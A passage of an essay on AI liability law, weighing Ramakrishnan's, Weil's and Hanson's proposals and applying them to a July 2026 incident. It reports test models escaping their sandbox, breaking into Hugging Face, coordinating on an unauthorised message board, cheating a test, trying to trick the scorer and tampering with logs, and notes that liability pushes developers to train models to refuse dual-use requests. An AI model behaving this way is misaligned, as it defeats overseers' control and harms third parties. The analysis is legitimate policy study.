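The second side effect begins when a developer learns that it has caused more harm than it can pay for. The developer stays in business until the court reaches a judgment, and further losses would fall mostly on other people. It may therefore take a large risk in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection", a term from finance. An AI company could gamble by racing faster to build superhuman AI.

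Suppose a developer worth $50 billion faces an $80 billion claim. It can spend $20 billion rushing out a new model that has a one in five chance of earning $100 billion. Apart from any danger to the public, the bet's expected earnings equal its $20 billion cost.

- If the developer is sure to lose the case, caution leaves its owners with nothing. The bet gives them a one in five chance of keeping $50 billion, so it is worth $10 billion to them.
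- If the developer has an even chance of winning, caution is worth $25 billion. The bet is worth $30 billion if it doesn't affect the trial, but only $20 billion if the rushed release cuts the chance of winning to one in four.

The second case shows why Ramakrishnan expects negligence to reduce the temptation. The developer has some chance of escaping liability, and reckless behaviour after the accident could turn the jury against it. On these figures, that chance alone would not make the developer give up the bet. It would also have to expect its recklessness to count against it at trial, and a judge might not let the jury hear about what it did after the accident.

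The largest companies can survive very large judgments, as Trout found when he considered a $20 billion loss, so ordinary lawsuits are unlikely to push them into this position. Weil's punitive damages might, because they could bankrupt a company after a near miss, when it still has a dangerous model and perhaps years to wait for the verdict. Ramakrishnan doesn't apply his argument to Weil's scheme, but the argument is a serious problem for any plan that uses the threat of bankruptcy to make AI companies careful.

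### Ramakrishnan's disagreement with Weil

Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's case against negligence. In a manuscript dated July 2026, Weil repeated that negligence law can't deal with behaviour that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a system that might behave that way may itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

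If he is right, negligence covers the decision to build or release a system, a decision Weil thought it usually missed. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. The defendants argued instead that they had taken reasonable care. The drug case is extreme, though. Most AI models are useful to many people, and it is harder to call a company careless for releasing something whose benefits might exceed its risks.

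The two also disagree about causation. Weil worries that even if a developer carelessly skipped a test, victims will struggle to show that the test would have prevented their injury. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless and the missing precaution was meant to prevent that kind of accident. That would help the hospitals in the earlier example, whose lawyers would otherwise have to guess what a skipped test would have found.

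Weil responded to the concern that liability would hold back innovation by proposing to subsidise useful AI and still charge developers for harm. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change how a developer trains its model. Suppose a user asks for code that has a good use but that a criminal could misuse. A developer that must pay for any misuse will train its model to refuse, however large the subsidy. Only a subsidy for answering that kind of request would change this, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could run such a scheme.

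### Four remedies that come after the harm

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider these changes:

- extra damages if a developer harmed someone and did not discover and disclose it, or did not take reasonable steps to do so
- extra damages if the developer had not hired competent, independent outsiders to look regularly for that kind of danger
- personal liability for officers and directors if the developer caused a catastrophe without having hired such outsiders
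- penalties, extra damages or personal liability if the developer caused a catastrophe after neglecting a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented it

The first of these would change the developer's decision in the chatbot example. If damages tripled for a company that had not investigated, skipping the study would cost it an expected $45 million, compared with $38 million for doing it. But if victims could prove the cause only one time in ten without the study, skipping it would cost an expected $18 million, and the developer would still prefer to skip it.

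Extra damages also have no effect on a company that ordinary damages would bankrupt. Personal liability might have an effect, because directors care about their own money even when the company has none left. But all four remedies apply only after someone has been harmed, and usually only after the victim has won in court.

Ramakrishnan considers the ideas worth exploring but doubts that they could outweigh the incentives liability creates, especially for harms large enough to bankrupt a developer. He wants laws that require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and that give independent firms or government officials the power to check their work before anyone is hurt. In a 2025 paper with Dean Ball, he described a range of such rules, from duties to disclose risky activities to the close supervision governments give nuclear plants.

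### Why he changed his mind

Two years earlier, Ramakrishnan had been much more confident in lawsuits. On 24 September 2024, five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Wall Street Journal published his op-ed *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI*. He wanted to build on tort law rather than adopt detailed regulation, which he said might be premature because researchers understood little about AI safety and "highly dangerous capabilities haven't yet emerged".

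Ramakrishnan quotes the op-ed in a footnote to the 2026 article and explains the change. He writes that researchers still understand little about AI safety, but "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging". The article's examples include OpenAI's June finding on biological threats and Anthropic's decision in April to delay the public release of a model because of its hacking abilities.

The op-ed had departed from the Lawfare article he wrote that May with van der Merwe and Anderljung, and his 2026 position is in one sense closer to that article. Weil described the article as treating tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrived. By June 2026, Amodei had also moved towards regulation before harm and had given much the same reason.

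The new capabilities explain why Ramakrishnan thinks regulation has become urgent, but not his objection about information, which would have applied in 2024 too. In 2024 he saw ignorance about AI safety as a reason not to write detailed rules, whereas in 2026 he sees it as a reason to make developers investigate. The two conclusions are compatible, because a government can require an investigation without knowing what it will find.

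In the abstract of his 22 June draft, which The ALI Adviser reproduced, he had already written that society urgently needed regulation before harm occurs and called liability "actively perverse" in some respects. The break-in at Hugging Face came in July, so it did not cause the change.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when they broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They were running with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was responsible for most of what happened.

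OpenAI invited investigators from the model evaluator METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described agents that used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack over several days. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents had used the board. They had found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and had also tried to tamper with the logs.

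Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour had first emerged more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

Hugging Face was the main victim. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on other companies' services. The law professor Keith Porcaro wrote on 29 July that the reported loss of data, which was answers to a hacking test, had so far been "fairly benign". Hugging Face presumably had some costs, since it used outside forensic specialists, but these losses were tiny compared with the catastrophes that worry safety advocates.

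Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, complained that the debate over the attack had left unanswered the basic question of who should pay when models go wrong. He expected someone to argue in court eventually that such systems call for strict liability. OpenAI's (2026) first announcement, on 21 July, had presented the two companies as partners in responding to the incident. This suggests a practical weakness of near-miss damages, which depend on a victim who wants to sue, because a victim in the same industry might prefer to cooperate.

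### Whether a victim could win

A victim would have a fairly good case that OpenAI had been careless. OpenAI missed warnings, and it wrote in its technical report (2026) that the guardrails it already used on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. A victim could therefore name a specific precaution, which Weil feared would often be impossible. The facts of this incident support Ramakrishnan's view that negligence law can deal with surprising behaviour by an AI system.

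The harder problem is whether tort law covers the kind of loss involved. Ramakrishnan discusses a hypothetical model that repeatedly gets into a company's database without damaging or destroying anything. The company still has to spend a lot of money to understand the threat and protect itself, but he writes that tort law offers it no remedy. A court would have to create a new duty of care, perhaps modelled on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

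He would also let a victim reach a jury by showing only that a model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it. The agents' conduct would probably qualify. Product liability would be less useful, because it generally covers products a company has sold or distributed, and OpenAI was running these models internally.

Porcaro would go further and treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, another name for an abnormally dangerous one. The company that hosts a model and the company that uses it could then each owe the victim the full amount, and the parties wouldn't have to argue over what counts as careful testing. He admits that courts have traditionally reserved this rule for physical harm. The model bill that the Future of Life Institute published the same month would bar developers from arguing in their defense that an AI model "acted on its own".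 But the bill covers only catastrophic harm, so it probably wouldn't help Hugging Face either.

### The break-in as a near miss

The break-in fits Hanson's definition of a near miss if a court accepts that the victims suffered a legal injury. Of his eight conditions, agency clearly applied, and deception and negligent monitoring probably did. Lawyers could argue about three others, since the models had wide abilities but a narrow task, bypassed their owner's controls, and took test answers that did not belong to the owner.

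As an illustration only, suppose the victims lost $5 million in all and Hanson's formula has the same values as before, a fixed sum of $1 million and a multiplier of 2. OpenAI would owe $48 million if three conditions contributed to the harm and $384 million if six did. Hanson wanted a formula that would leave juries little to decide, but here a jury's decision on three arguable conditions would change the amount owed by a factor of eight.

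Weil's method bases punitive damages on the chance that the same decision would have led to something much worse. If a jury put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.01%, the punitive damages would be $100 million, and at 0.2% they would be $2 billion. A court that followed the Supreme Court's usual single-digit limit would allow at most $45 million in punitive damages, nine times the $5 million in compensation.

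A jury choosing between those estimates would want to know what the agents might have done in other circumstances. METR has asked for investigations that would cover this question, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also wants investigators to find out whether the agents deceived people, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the causes. The damages Weil proposes therefore depend on the kind of investigation that, according to Ramakrishnan, the threat of damages can discourage.

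The incident weakens one objection to near-miss liability, which is that a dangerous AI system would give no warning before a catastrophe. The agents attacked early and for a small reward, so they resemble the reckless, short-sighted systems that Weil expected to reveal themselves. We learn little from the incident about a more patient system, which might have behaved well throughout the same test.

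It also gives some support to Hanson's assumption that precautions against small accidents help prevent large ones. OpenAI's plan includes stronger limits on network access, closer monitoring of its models' reasoning and a faster response to incidents, all of which would probably help against a worse escape. If the company had corrected only the scoring system, the same agents might have caused trouble elsewhere.

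Porcaro, citing Reuters, wrote that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible for the attack until nearly a week afterwards, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A smaller company with weaker security might never have noticed the intrusion or learned who caused it. OpenAI would then have paid no damages under either Hanson's or Weil's proposal.

The evidence on whether fear of lawsuits limits disclosure is mixed. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report that a victim's lawyer would find useful, which is hard to explain if that fear controls what companies reveal. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour had begun in May. A company worried about liability might set such a limit, but so might one that wanted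 quick answers about the attack.

### What people asked for afterwards

Liability still had supporters after the break-in. Porcaro presented strict liability as a modest step that state legislatures could take without waiting for agreement about extinction risk. In September, City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute think tank, published *An Old-School Solution to the New Problems of AI* (2026), whose subtitle calls the traditional tort system "well equipped" for this century's problems.

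METR asked for access so that independent researchers could investigate the root causes of serious misbehaviour, which it expected to take weeks or months. It also wanted narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner. This would address Ramakrishnan's worry fairly directly, since outsiders don't have to pay the damages if they find something bad. But as long as such investigations are voluntary, the developer can decide what the outsiders see.

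On LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted companies to give outsiders the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wanted legislation to require it for incidents above a certain severity if companies refused.

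The comparison with plane crashes is useful because federal law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from use in civil suits for damages. An airline can therefore help the board find the cause of a crash with somewhat less fear of having to pay damages as a result, and victims can still sue with evidence they gather themselves. A similar rule for AI would let an investigation begin when an agent escapes, even if it hasn't hurt anyone and nobody wants to sue.
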